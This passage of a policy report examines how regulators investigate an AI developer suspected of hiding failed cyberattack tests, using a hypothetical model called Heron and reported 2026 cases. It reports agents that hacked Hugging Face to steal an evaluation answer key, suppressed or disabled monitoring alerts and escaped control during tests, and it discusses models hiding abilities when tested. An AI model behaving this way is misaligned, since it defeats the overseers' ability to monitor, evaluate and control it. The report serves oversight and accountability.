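| Refer | Another body has the power to act | The card is accurate, but Larkfield told investors that Heron had never gone over the limit |
| Settle informally | The fault looks innocent and the developer can fix it before anyone relies on it | Someone pasted in the wrong table, and Larkfield corrects the card and delays Heron until it has stronger safeguards |
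| Open a case | The evidence points to a breach, and only compulsory powers can answer the remaining questions | Larkfield confirms the five runs but cannot show why it left three out |

Informal settlement is the easiest outcome to misuse. Correcting a false system card protects later readers, but it doesn't establish who wrote it or whether they knew it was false. Overseers should settle informally only when the problem appears to be a mistake, and record what the developer has promised to do and by when.

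### Assessment, inquiry and investigation in research misconduct

American universities that receive federal health funding handle allegations of research misconduct in stages. The Office of Research Integrity (2025), which oversees them, revised its rule for allegations received on or after 1 January 2026. Ropes & Gray's *ORI Issues Final Changes to Research Misconduct Regulations* (2024) describes the revised process as having three parts. The rule defines falsification to include omitting results so that the record misrepresents the research, which is close to what the contractor says Larkfield did.

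| Stage | Question | Test | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Does the allegation warrant an inquiry? | The conduct would be misconduct, the rule covers the research, and the allegation is credible and specific enough for staff to identify possible evidence | "Promptly", with no number of days |
| Inquiry | Does it warrant an investigation? | There is a reasonable basis for thinking the conduct falls under the rule, and early fact-finding indicates that the allegation may have substance | 90 days, or longer if the inquiry report gives reasons |
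| Investigation | Did misconduct occur? | More likely than not, the accused departed significantly from accepted practice, and did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly | Starts within 30 days of the decision to investigate and ends within 180 days, unless the Office grants an extension |

A university's assessment of a misconduct allegation resembles triage because staff use only information they can easily obtain. The inquiry is closer to a preliminary review. The university may interview people during the inquiry but doesn't have to, and the accused can comment on the inquiry report. The university cannot find anyone guilty of misconduct, or decide whether they acted knowingly, until the investigation.

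A university can clear someone at the inquiry stage by concluding that an error was honest. The Office had proposed to forbid this but dropped the idea, according to Report on Research Compliance (2024). The final rule only requires the inquiry report to note any evidence of honest error. This spares people a long investigation over a copying mistake, but it also lets a sympathetic reviewer end a case before anyone has read all the records.

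The rule is stricter about settlements. A university that wants to stop because the accused has confessed or settled must tell the Office beforehand. It must also get a written admission that covers every element of misconduct and explain how it established that the admission covers everything the person did. An AI overseer could ask the same of a developer that offers to correct a system card if the review ends quietly.

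These time limits are far too long for a model release. An inquiry, the gap before an investigation and the investigation can take 300 days in total, and many universities told the Office that 180 days was too short for an investigation alone. If the Attorney General's staff took the full 90 days over Heron, they would finish 82 days after its release. A proposal that the Office abandoned would suit them better. It would have moved an allegation automatically to an inquiry if the university had not finished its assessment in 30 days. With a limit of a few days, the same default would stop an urgent allegation from stalling before an inquiry.

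A university controls its laboratories and can copy a researcher's files on the morning it tells them about the allegation. A company's board can do much the same, but a regulator has to ask the developer for evidence or use legal powers to get it. The research model is therefore most practical for boards, although a board, like a university, may want to protect its own reputation.

### The EU's first requests for information

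The European Commission's AI Office has been conducting preliminary inquiries since the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's Claude models broke into three organisations' systems during tests. Neither case involved concealment, because both companies disclosed what had happened.

The European Commission's first contact with OpenAI and Anthropic was informal. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported on 31 July that both companies had briefed the Commission before making the incidents public and would send it more information. An official said the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally". The Commission could not yet compel an answer because its enforcement powers began on 2 August.

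The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a lawyer's account for providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Each was titled "Simple request for information". Developers of the most advanced models got extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce serious risks. Despite this title, the Commission can fine a GPAI developer for ignoring a request, according to a guide on Mondaq. A request must state its legal basis, its purpose and the information required, set a deadline and warn of the fines.

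The Commission confirmed that it had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said about ten requests concerned safety and about twenty concerned copyright, and confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. She also said the Commission had enclosed guidance on how to conduct an outside evaluation. This was sensible because a company that has received the standard in writing will find it harder to claim confusion later.

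In October the Commission turned to the break-ins. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient. The Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and asked whether they had affected organisations in the EU, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026), from the small French technology site KultureGeek, adds that each company received two requests and that their replies arrived on 24 November. That would fit a general request in August and a specific one in October.

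Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal cases against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The latest report, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), described the same position on 6 December.

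The Commission may first have to settle whether the AI Act applies. The Act exempts research, and Constantin reports that lawyers argue the exemption covers testing. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A preliminary review is the right place to settle this, because a formal case over conduct the Act doesn't cover would waste time. The exemption should matter less for Heron, since Larkfield wrote the system card for a model it is about to sell.

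By 6 December the Commission had been in contact with the two companies for at least 128 days without opening a case. That delay may be tolerable for incidents the public already knew about, but if a developer had concealed failed tests, the same delay could leave customers relying on a false system card for four months.

### The argument for checking first

An overseer with compulsory powers could skip the preliminary review and open a case on every credible allegation. The argument against doing so has four premises:

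1. Many allegations are mistaken.
2. Formal investigations are costly.
3. Opening a case harms a developer even if the overseer later clears it.
4. A short check can tell which allegations deserve a case.

The NRC substantiated only about 22% of concerns about nuclear reactors, which offers some support for the claim that many allegations are mistaken. But a concern can be true and still go unsubstantiated. If the only proof is a log on the developer's servers, an outside reviewer may be unable to tell a true allegation from a false one. This is a good reason to check allegations before acting on them, but not to treat an unsuccessful check as proof of innocence. A reviewer who closes a file for lack of evidence should give that as the reason, and should not write that the developer did nothing wrong.

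The Office of Research Integrity estimates how many hours of paperwork each stage takes. For each case, it allows 80 hours to document the assessment, 160 to secure records and start the inquiry, 88 for the inquiry and its notices, and 474 for the investigation, mostly for transcribing interviews and writing the report. An investigator would have to secure the records anyway, so the early stages add 168 hours to every allegation and save 474 hours each time they close one. They therefore reduce total paperwork only if they close more than about 35% of allegations (168/474).

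These figures cover paperwork in one field and assume that every case goes through every stage. A formal case against a large AI company would also involve lawyers, technical experts and possibly years in court, so the threshold for AI is probably well below 35%. Even so, a preliminary review only adds delay if almost every review leads to a formal case.

When a release is near, the most serious objection to a preliminary review is delay. A review could save the office hundreds of hours and still leave the public worse off if Heron went on sale in the meantime. Overseers should therefore set a deadline that leaves time to act on the findings before the release, and should open a case by default if they miss it. They can also decide whether to stop a release separately from whether to open a case. The European Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings if there is an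 urgent risk of serious damage, while California's Attorney General would have to ask a court for such measures.

When an overseer opens a formal case, customers may postpone contracts, investors may become nervous, and the developer's staff will spend weeks with lawyers, even if the explanation turns out to be a stray password. A preliminary review avoids much of this harm as long as it stays private. Bloomberg learned of the planned EU cases from people who asked for anonymity because the information was confidential, so OpenAI and Anthropic faced headlines about formal investigations before any had begun.

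Records may also be lost if overseers question the developer discreetly. Someone who has been warned might delete them deliberately, or a messaging system might erase old conversations on schedule while overseers wait for a reply. The research-misconduct rule requires universities, whenever possible, to secure records before or when they notify the accused. If the accused then knowingly destroys relevant records, the destruction counts as evidence of misconduct.

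A regulator can partly protect the evidence by sending a preservation letter, which lists the types of records the developer must keep and instructs it to switch off automatic deletion. The letter can't physically prevent anyone from deleting a file, but it makes a deletion much harder to explain as routine. In California, it is a crime to destroy records deliberately to keep them out of a lawful investigation. If the developer refuses or answers evasively, the regulator can ask a court for a preservation order. The regulator should send the letter with its first question, because the letter can't protect records deleted before it arrives.

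In a preliminary review, reviewers can often establish within days whether a test took place and what the result was, but they will rarely learn that quickly who decided to leave a result out, or why. They should therefore not close an allegation only because they lack proof that the developer acted knowingly, if the other elements look sound and that proof would be in the developer's own messages.

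A short check also makes it easy to drop an awkward case quietly. The developer may be powerful, the office may be overworked, and a closed file seldom attracts attention. Under the research rule, a university doesn't have to tell the person who complained how the inquiry ended. The Commission can close proceedings only by issuing a decision, and if a downstream provider's complaint started them, it must hear from that provider first. It can reopen a case that it closed on the basis of misleading information. But these rules apply only once the Commission has opened proceedings, so they don't cover an allegation dropped before then.

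A second reader could catch some of the true allegations that a preliminary review wrongly closes. Suppose an office closes 60 of every 100 allegations after this review, and six of the 60 were true. A colleague who spends two hours on each closed file and catches half the mistakes would recover three true allegations in 120 hours, or 40 hours each, compared with 474 hours for an investigation. The second reader should not report to the first, and should see the source's original message as well as the reviewer's summary, since a summary can leave out the detail that made the allegation credible. The office could also publish how many allegations it closes each year and on what grounds, without naming anyone.

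On balance, a separate preliminary review is justified, but only if it has a deadline and a record. Without them, an overseer would do better to open more formal investigations and drop the weak ones later.

### Checking the allegation about Heron

The Attorney General's staff begin by writing the contractor's claim as a sentence that a log could disprove: "Before publishing Heron's system card, Larkfield ran the 20-network test five times on the version it plans to release, exceeded its limit in three runs, and published only the other two." They specify "the version it plans to release" because the high scores may have come from a version without safeguards. They write a separate sentence for the claim about danger, that Heron can break into more than ten of the networks. They log any other possible breach they find as a new allegation, so that the review stays small enough to finish.

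Next they secure what they can without Larkfield's help. They save dated copies of the system card, the safety framework and the launch announcement, because Larkfield could edit all three overnight. They ask the contractor for the original image files and the engineer for a signed account of what the logs contained. They also draft a preservation letter covering test logs, transcripts of what Heron did in each run, scoring code, drafts of the card, and messages about any of these. The letter lists "system logs for all testing tools" so that it covers the record of who opened the results page. It doesn't ask to see that record, because asking could alert Larkfield to the screenshots.

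Staff then compare the claim with Larkfield's published documents. The card for Larkfield's previous model reported an average over five runs of the same test, but Heron's card reports two runs and no average. This difference gives staff a reason to ask how many times Larkfield ran the test on Heron without pointing to the contractor, though it doesn't prove that there were five runs. Staff also check which version of the framework was in force, and ask the Office of Emergency Services whether Larkfield has filed any summary that mentions the test.

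The two published scores are the lowest of the five in the screenshots. There are ten possible pairs, so someone who picked without looking at the scores would have had a one in ten chance of picking that one, which counts against a random choice. The pattern doesn't help staff decide between concealment and a stray password, because a password that made the networks easier to enter would also have raised the scores of the runs that Larkfield threw out.

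An independent expert can say whether the results would count as a failure. Larkfield's framework sets a limit of ten networks but doesn't specify whether it applies to each run or to the average. Under either reading, the five runs together are over the limit. The expert works out how many runs Larkfield would have to discard to bring the average down to ten or below:

| Runs discarded | Average of the rest | Over the limit? |
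|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | Yes |
| 14 | 10.5 | Yes |
| 12 and 13 | 10.3 | Yes |
| 12 and 14 | 10.0 | No |
| 13 and 14 | 9.7 | No |
| 12, 13 and 14 | 8.5 | No |

Discarding any single run leaves the average above ten. If the limit applies to the average, Larkfield's reply therefore needs to give staff a good reason to discard at least two of the high-scoring runs, including the one that scored 14. If the limit applies to each run, the reply needs to give a good reason to discard all three.

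The expert does not need to know which company is involved. Staff can describe a model, a set of simulated networks and a limit without naming anyone. They should still check whether the expert has ties to Larkfield or its rivals. For this they can use the test in the Commission's rules for appointing evaluators, which covers shared ownership, staff and funding, and contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. In Europe, the AI Office can also draw on a scientific panel whose members have signed declarations of confidentiality, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that the panel can itself issue an alert by simple majority, which allows the Commission to request information from the developer.

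When staff should contact the developer depends on how much they can learn without its help. If Heron were six months from release, they could first spend several weeks gathering outside evidence. But release is a week away and the decisive records are on Larkfield's servers, so waiting would gain them little. They send the preservation letter and their questions together to Larkfield's general counsel, not to the manager of the testing team. They ask first for the single table of test runs and give Larkfield 48 hours to provide it.

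Finally, staff write down their reasons, whatever they decide. The research rule requires enough detail for an outsider to later review why a university did not go further, and the university must keep the file for seven years. The Office of Research Integrity estimates that documenting a decision not to open an inquiry takes about ten hours. For Heron, staff should record what they checked, what they could not check, and what new evidence would change their minds.

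| Days to release | What the Attorney General's staff do |
|---|---|
| 9 | Receive the screenshots; save copies of the card, framework and announcement |
| 8 | Hear from the engineer; open the review; write down the exact claim; show the contractor the draft questions |
| 7 | Send Larkfield the preservation letter and questions; send the expert an anonymous description |
| 5 | Receive Larkfield's table; start drafting court papers in case they need them |
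| 4 | Get the expert's view of the reply |
| 3 | Draft a decision with reasons and give it to a second reader |
| 2 | A senior official decides |
| 1 | Keep free for going to court |
| 0 | Planned release |

Larkfield replies on time. Its table confirms all five runs and their scores, and shows that every run used the version due for release. Larkfield marks the three high-scoring runs "invalid" and explains that a technician had left a password in a readable file on the simulated networks. The expert considers this plausible but says it matters only if Heron found and used the password, which the transcripts would show. Larkfield says it needs three weeks to remove sensitive material from the transcripts. It offers to add a footnote about the discarded runs to the system card, but refuses to postpone the release.

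The second reader argues for accepting the footnote, since customers would at least learn that the other runs existed. But they would also read that those runs were invalid, a claim nobody outside Larkfield has been able to check. The footnote would not reveal who discarded the runs or whether they had seen the scores first. Staff have confirmed as much as they can through voluntary questions, and they still need records that Larkfield won't hand over in time. Two days before the release, the senior official opens a formal investigation.

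## The formal investigation

Two days before Heron's release, the Attorney General's office orders Larkfield to produce the records that the office had been requesting. California law lets the office subpoena documents and witnesses before it sues anyone. If Larkfield refuses or sends very little, the office has to ask a judge to order compliance, and only a court can decide that Larkfield broke the law. Larkfield can learn what it is accused of, answer with evidence, and appeal if it loses.

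The office also prepares to ask a court for a temporary order against the release. To avoid arguing about Heron before a judge the next morning, Larkfield agrees in writing to hold the model back for 30 days, hand over the transcripts and let an outside evaluator repeat the cyberattack test. The agreement to repeat the test is valuable because a subpoena for documents doesn't clearly entitle California to run a model. In Europe, the Commission could have demanded the same access and fined Larkfield for refusing.

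### The European Commission's powers and the developer's rights

The European Commission set out its procedure in Regulation 2026/1755, in force since 10 August 2026. It can use its investigative powers before it opens a case, so opening one mainly requires it to hear the developer before fining it and to end the case with a decision.

When the Commission orders a developer to give access to a model, it must specify the technical means of access, the components covered and the deadline. It can demand the weights, the source code, the servers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model runs. It can also demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Investigators of concealment may need all of this, because the disputed result often comes from an internal version, while customers can reach only the finished product with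 its filters on. The Commission can also set a minimum speed, so that a developer can't comply by providing a connection too slow to finish a long test.

The Commission may make the developer switch off logging of the inspectors' activity where this is needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A developer that could watch the inspectors work might learn which failure they suspected and prepare its explanation before they had finished. But without a log, the developer can't check whether the inspectors ran the test properly. Inspectors should therefore record every prompt, setting and output themselves, and give the developer that record along with the preliminary findings.

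Outside experts can do the testing. The Commission can recruit them through an open call, keep a standing list, or directly appoint members of its scientific panel. In a field this small, many good evaluators will have worked for some developer in the past year. Under the regulation, the Commission must consider such contracts, but they don't automatically exclude anyone. The developer may send reasoned objections to a particular expert.

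Heron would probably qualify for an interim measure after Larkfield's reply, since the company has confirmed three scores over its limit and hasn't yet supported its excuse. The Commission would also have to show that the case is urgent because there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act covers. The regulation sets no maximum length for interim measures, so a developer that thought one had lasted too long would have to persuade the Commission to end it or go to court.

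The developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. The answer can't exceed 50 pages, not counting annexes that contain only evidence. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late, but can extend the deadline for good reasons. Three weeks should be enough for a company that kept its records in order, but it is tight for one that has to reconstruct dozens of tests from scattered files.

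The Commission can reopen a case if it closed the case on misleading information, if the developer breaks a binding commitment, or if the model's risks change significantly. It has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for documents, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten years plus any time spent in court. For continuing conduct, the five years begin only when the conduct stops. The regulation doesn't settle whether a developer that leaves a false system card online is continuing the breach. If it is, the five years for Heron won't begin until Larkfield corrects the card.

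### Proving that a developer hid a result

Investigators have to compare what the developer did with what it told people, and most of the work is establishing what it did. They begin by listing every run of the disputed test, including unpublished ones. An evaluation database holds the scores, but someone may have deleted some of them. Compute logs record which jobs ran on the company's specialised chips, when, and often which saved version of the model they loaded. Staff mention runs that surprised them in their messages to each other. Different people usually keep these records, so removing every trace of a run is harder than removing its score.

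Each run of Heron's test takes about 400 chip-hours. Larkfield's cloud provider billed 2,060 chip-hours to the test, which fits five full runs and one that crashed early. Another complete run would have added about 400 chip-hours to the bill. The bill is especially useful because Larkfield doesn't control the provider's copy.

This method works less well for small tests. A set of 400 multiple-choice questions uses so little computing that it is hard to pick out among other jobs, and a test that staff send to a model already running on a shared server may leave no separate job record. Companies also delete logs on a schedule to save space. A gap in the logs that begins after the preservation letter arrived is much more suspicious than one that began a year earlier.

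Investigators next match each test run to what the developer told others, including in the system card, regulatory filings, sales presentations and board papers. Vague descriptions make this difficult. One model name may cover a dozen saved versions, and a card that reports "testing during development" could refer to any of them. Investigators can compare each version's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, to check whether the tested model was the one on sale. If the developer discarded the tested version, they can only show how its successor behaves.

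Repeating the test on the same version can then show whether the original result was sound. The evaluator also has to reproduce the instructions, tools, time limits, safeguards and scoring program, since a change to any of these can change the score. A developer that knows which test is in dispute could train a new version to fail only that test, which is another reason to check the hash.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In tests of dangerous abilities, this usually makes a pass less trustworthy than a failure, because hiding a skill is easier than faking one. With access to the weights, evaluators can briefly train a copy on similar tasks, which often brings out abilities the model was holding back. They should also read the transcripts, because if a model cheats, its final score alone won't show what it could do honestly. In *MultiState Letter to OpenAI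 re Hugging Face* (2026), a group of states wrote that OpenAI's agent attacked Hugging Face to steal the answer key to its own safety evaluation.

Finally, investigators establish who knew and when by setting out in date order what the company had learned and what it was telling people. California's suit of May 2026 over a data breach at the genetic testing company 23andMe relies on this kind of comparison, which doesn't require a confession if the dates are right. According to the California Department of Justice's *Consumer Protection* (2026), the company was negotiating a ransom with the hacker, who had told it about several weaknesses in its systems, when it told customers that no security incident had occurred within those systems.

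Conversations leave no such record, and an executive may truthfully say that they read only a summary, perhaps one that an AI system wrote. Legal privilege is another obstacle. It can protect what an engineer told the company's lawyers about a bad score, but not the score itself, so investigators should ask for the underlying files. They should read the documents before interviewing managers, because a witness who doesn't know what the logs contain has less chance to tailor an account to them.

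### Whether chance could explain a passing re-run

If a stray password explains Heron's high scores, Heron should pass the test without it. The outside evaluator confirms the version, removes the password and repeats the test. Heron breaks into nine networks, and Larkfield argues that this result settles the matter.

A model that is really over the limit will often pass a single run, however. In the five original runs, Heron broke into 56 of 100 networks. If the password made no difference, the best guess is that Heron has a 56% chance of breaking into any one network. Assuming independent attempts, the probability that it breaks into exactly *k* of 20 is

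C(20, *k*) × 0.56^*k* × 0.44^(20 − *k*),

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* networks from 20. Adding this up for every *k* from 0 to 10 gives 37%. Heron would therefore pass more than one run in three even though its average was over the limit.

If Larkfield is right, the two published runs are a better guide. Heron broke into 17 of 40 networks in those, or 42.5%, which gives it an 82% chance of passing a single run. A pass is thus about twice as likely if Larkfield is right as if the password made no difference, and that is weak evidence. More runs would help:

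| Number of re-runs | Chance the average is ten or below if Heron's rate is 56% | Same chance if its rate is 42.5% | How strongly a pass favours Larkfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 82% | About 2 to 1 |
| 5 | 13% | 95% | About 7 to 1 |
| 10 | 5% | 99% | About 20 to 1 |
| 20 | 1% | Over 99% | About 110 to 1 |

The evaluator and Larkfield agree on ten runs in total before anyone sees another score, because a company that could stop at any time would stop after a good result. The ten runs total 106 of 200 networks, an average of 10.6 per run. That total is about 60 times as likely if the true rate is 56% than if it is 42.5%.

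The re-runs count heavily against Larkfield's explanation but don't prove that Heron's true average is above ten. The margin of error is about 1.4 networks either way, so the true figure could be as low as 9.2. The calculation also treats all the networks as equally hard. If some are nearly always easy and others nearly always hard, scores will vary less than the formula predicts, so a lucky pass is less likely. A fault that affects a whole run, such as a slow server, would make scores vary more.

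The formula also helps explain the original scores. A model with a steady 56% rate would produce a range at least as wide as 8 to 14 about 40% of the time. The range therefore doesn't by itself show that something went wrong in some of the runs, and Larkfield didn't need a password to explain it.

The transcripts show that Heron opened the password file only in the run that scored 14. The other four runs still average 10.5. The file's creation date shows that it was on the simulated networks during all five runs. If its presence alone made a run invalid, the two runs that Larkfield published were invalid as well.

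Messages and access records show that the manager of the testing team opened all five scores one morning and marked the three highest invalid that afternoon. Nobody opened the transcripts until after the preservation letter arrived. The manager says that a technician had mentioned the password that week and that it seemed the obvious cause. The manager may have honestly believed this, but it doesn't explain why they kept the two low scores. Nothing so far shows whether Larkfield's executives knew about the three highest scores.

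### California's case against OpenAI

California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how a formal investigation can go when a company and a regulator disagree about the company's obligations. OpenAI announced the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July 2026. Other states acted before California. The multistate letter is dated 4 August, and that same month *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), from the Alabama Attorney General's Office, ordered the company to appear in an investigation under Alabama's deceptive trade practices law.

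California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents, promising to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and announced the subpoena the next day. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into security incidents involving OpenAI's models. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

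The state sued on 16 November, 47 days after serving the subpoena. By comparison, California and other states began investigating 23andMe in 2023, and California sued in 2026.

The complaint runs to 31 pages, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), and makes two legal claims. One is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The other is that its testing is a public nuisance. Most of the allegations concern unsafe testing, but some concern what OpenAI told the public and the state:

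| Unsafe testing | Misleading or incomplete accounts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment | It assured the public that it tested under strict controls and constant oversight |
| It removed or left out safeguards while training and experimenting | It made deceptive promises about safety and security |
| It ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped before the attack | It refused to give the state details of all the incidents it knew about |

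The state objects to OpenAI's description of how it ran its tests, which could be misleading even if every published score is accurate. The right-hand column contains no allegation that OpenAI hid a failed test in the sense of the five elements. The knowledge element is also unsettled. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports the Attorney General's allegation that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs of escape. OpenAI knew its assurances were wrong if it ignored the signs, but it may have believed them if it missed the signs. California can probably win either way, because a business practice can be fraudulent under the Unfair Competition Law if it is likely to deceive the public, whether or not the company meant to.

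The subpoena allegation is closer to concealment because a subpoena creates a duty to answer. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI sent "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's conclusion that "far more is required".

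OpenAI had told the office that it lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times. The state therefore knows that more records should exist, which is unusual in a dispute about withheld evidence. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the company reported these incidents itself, so they shouldn't count as 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

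OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what its models were doing. It had published a technical report and a separate independent report, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. He said the lawsuit appeared to single OpenAI out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company would keep working constructively with the office.

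OpenAI's reply lists what it published, which doesn't contradict California's main complaint about what the company didn't hand over in response to the subpoenas. A judge could settle much of the dispute by comparing the subpoenas' questions with OpenAI's answers. In OpenAI's favour, 47 days is not long to collect records of more than 80 incidents, and a company may object to an overly broad demand. But time pressure doesn't explain why a company would answer with blog posts that the state could already read. No court has ruled on any of this yet.

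The suit also gives the state another way to get the records. Once a case is in court, each side can demand documents, question witnesses under oath and ask a judge to penalise the other for withholding evidence. An overseer that receives inadequate answers can ask a court to enforce the subpoena or, if it already has enough evidence of a breach, sue and gather more evidence through the case. Suing is riskier because the state has to commit to its legal claims before it has seen all the records.

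Much of California's evidence came from OpenAI. The Associated Press reports that the complaint cites the company's disclosure in October that agents working inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Other developers may conclude that they should disclose less. Overseers can reduce this danger by seeking smaller penalties for companies that report problems promptly and answer questions fully, and by saying publicly that they do this. OpenAI might deserve a smaller penalty for its early disclosures, but its answers to the subpoenas give it a weaker claim to one if the state's account of them is right.

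### Inquiries that the accused company pays for

OpenAI's independent report is weaker as evidence because OpenAI commissioned it. Such an inquiry can still be useful, because its investigators may get into the company's systems within days and staff may speak more freely to them than to a prosecutor. A regulator with three technical experts might need months to understand what the company's contractors could explain in an afternoon.

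However, the company usually decides what the inquiry will cover, and it can choose a narrow question. California could read an excellent account of how agents reached Hugging Face and still not learn about the other losses of control, or whether OpenAI had misled anyone about its oversight. Investigators who hope for more work from AI companies also have a reason to be gentle about blame, even if they report every fact accurately.

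Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, established how widely staff knew that the car had dragged a pedestrian, which outsiders would have struggled to do. But the firm judged intent leniently, and Cruise later admitted to filing a false report. Though this is only one case, it suggests that overseers should rely on a commissioned inquiry more for what happened than for what people intended.

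What the company publishes also matters. In 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the law firm WilmerHale's review of Sam Altman's brief removal as chief executive, but not a full report. Readers could learn the firm's conclusions but had no way to check them. The company has published the independent report on its models, so outsiders can at least look for questions the report doesn't address.

An overseer should ask for the contract, the authors' instructions, a list of the records they saw, and any drafts the company commented on. If the company could veto findings, or if the authors saw only documents it selected, the report is little more than the company's own statement. The report is much stronger if the authors had direct access to the logs, could publish without permission and will answer the overseer's questions. Companies sometimes refuse to share the underlying interviews because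 lawyers conducted them. They often have the right to refuse, but the overseer may then give the conclusions less weight.

It is better still for the overseer to choose the investigators and bill the company, so that the company doesn't decide where they look. Under the Attorney General's agreement with Larkfield, Larkfield pays for the ten re-runs, while the Attorney General's office selects the evaluator and receives the results at the same time as the company.

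### Fines, corrections, halts and distrust

An overseer that has proved concealment can punish the developer, correct the false account, keep the model off the market, or stop believing the developer's other results. A fine is the most familiar remedy and probably the weakest in California. In the OpenAI case, the state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court found both named defendants liable and counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000.

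The total penalty can depend heavily on how courts count violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh. The total was that high because the courts counted individual communications as violations, at $1,250 each. A developer that sent a misleading system card to 100,000 customers might face a similarly large penalty. California is also asking the court to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct, which could matter more than the fines.

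Suppose Heron would earn Larkfield $40 million a month, and stronger safeguards would delay it by two months. Hiding the failure would then be worth $80 million. If Larkfield thinks it has an even chance of being caught, a fine has to exceed $160 million to make honesty cheaper. The maximum fine under SB 53 for one false statement is $1 million. The EU's 3% ceiling would be $60 million if Larkfield had yearly turnover of $2 billion. This calculation leaves out damage to the company's reputation and the personal risk to its managers, either of which may deter Larkfield more than the fine.

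Halting the release protects the public directly and takes away the money that concealment was meant to earn, but getting a court to order a halt can take months. California sued the property company MV Realty in December 2023 and obtained a preliminary injunction in September 2024, according to the same California Department of Justice page that describes the 23andMe suit. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days, but it usually lasts only until a fuller hearing. An overseer that expects to need a halt should therefore prepare the request during the preliminary review, or get the developer to agree to wait, as Larkfield did.

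Correcting the system card costs almost nothing and is the only remedy that gives readers the information they should have had originally. The corrected card should stay at the original address and carry a dated notice describing the change. If a developer quietly replaces the file, customers who relied on the old version may never find out. Scientific journals similarly keep retracted papers readable, with a warning attached. Correction alone is too mild a response to deliberate concealment, because a company could hide a result until someone noticed and face no further penalty.

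The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is more severe. In 1991, after makers of generic drugs had submitted false data and bribed its staff, it adopted what it now calls the Application Integrity Policy. If a company's misconduct raises serious doubts about the reliability of its data, the FDA can stop the scientific review of its pending applications until the company shows that the data are sound. The FDA expects the company to identify everyone involved, bring in outside auditors and correct what went wrong. In 2009 the agency used the policy to stop reviewing applications that relied on data from one of the drug maker Ranbaxy's factories in India, where it had found falsified data.

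The same reasoning applies well to AI, since a developer caught discarding bad scores on one test may have done the same on others. The other results in Heron's card came from the same team under the same manager, so the Attorney General has good reason to ask for outside checks of those too. There is less reason to distrust another division's work on a different model, and the Ranbaxy action similarly covered only data from one factory.

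The FDA can act on its distrust of a company's data because nobody may sell a new drug in the United States without its approval. Frontier AI models need no such approval, so an American regulator could not keep one off the market just by ceasing to trust a developer's system cards. It would need a court order or settlement that, for example, made the developer pay for independent verification of every safety-relevant test for two years. The European Commission could accept a similar promise as a binding commitment and reopen the case if the developer broke it. Customers and funders can stop trusting the developer's figures without anyone's permission, but they need to know that there is a problem.

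The Attorney General's staff decide to seek a mixture of these: a corrected card that lists all five original runs and the ten re-runs, stronger safeguards before any release, outside checks of Heron's other safety-relevant tests, and a penalty. They send Larkfield their draft findings and give it 21 days to answer, borrowing the EU's minimum. The 30-day hold would run out first, so Larkfield agrees to extend it until the office has considered the company's reply. Meanwhile, Heron's original system card is still on Larkfield's website.

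## Telling funders, partners and others at risk

Before Larkfield agreed to hold Heron back, several organisations were relying on the model's system card. Eight business customers had a preview version. A foundation was due to pay Larkfield the next $2 million of a research grant, and a state agency was about to choose between Heron and a rival's model. The Attorney General's office has to decide which of them to tell, when, and how much to say.

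### Who needs to know

Someone may need to know about a report because the model could hurt them, because they have funded or publicly backed the developer, or because they have legal powers that the overseer who first received the report lacks.

| Recipient | What they could do with the news | Harm if the allegation is false |
|---|---|---|
| Customers using the model | Restrict what it can reach; check their logs | Some hours of work, perhaps a cancelled contract |
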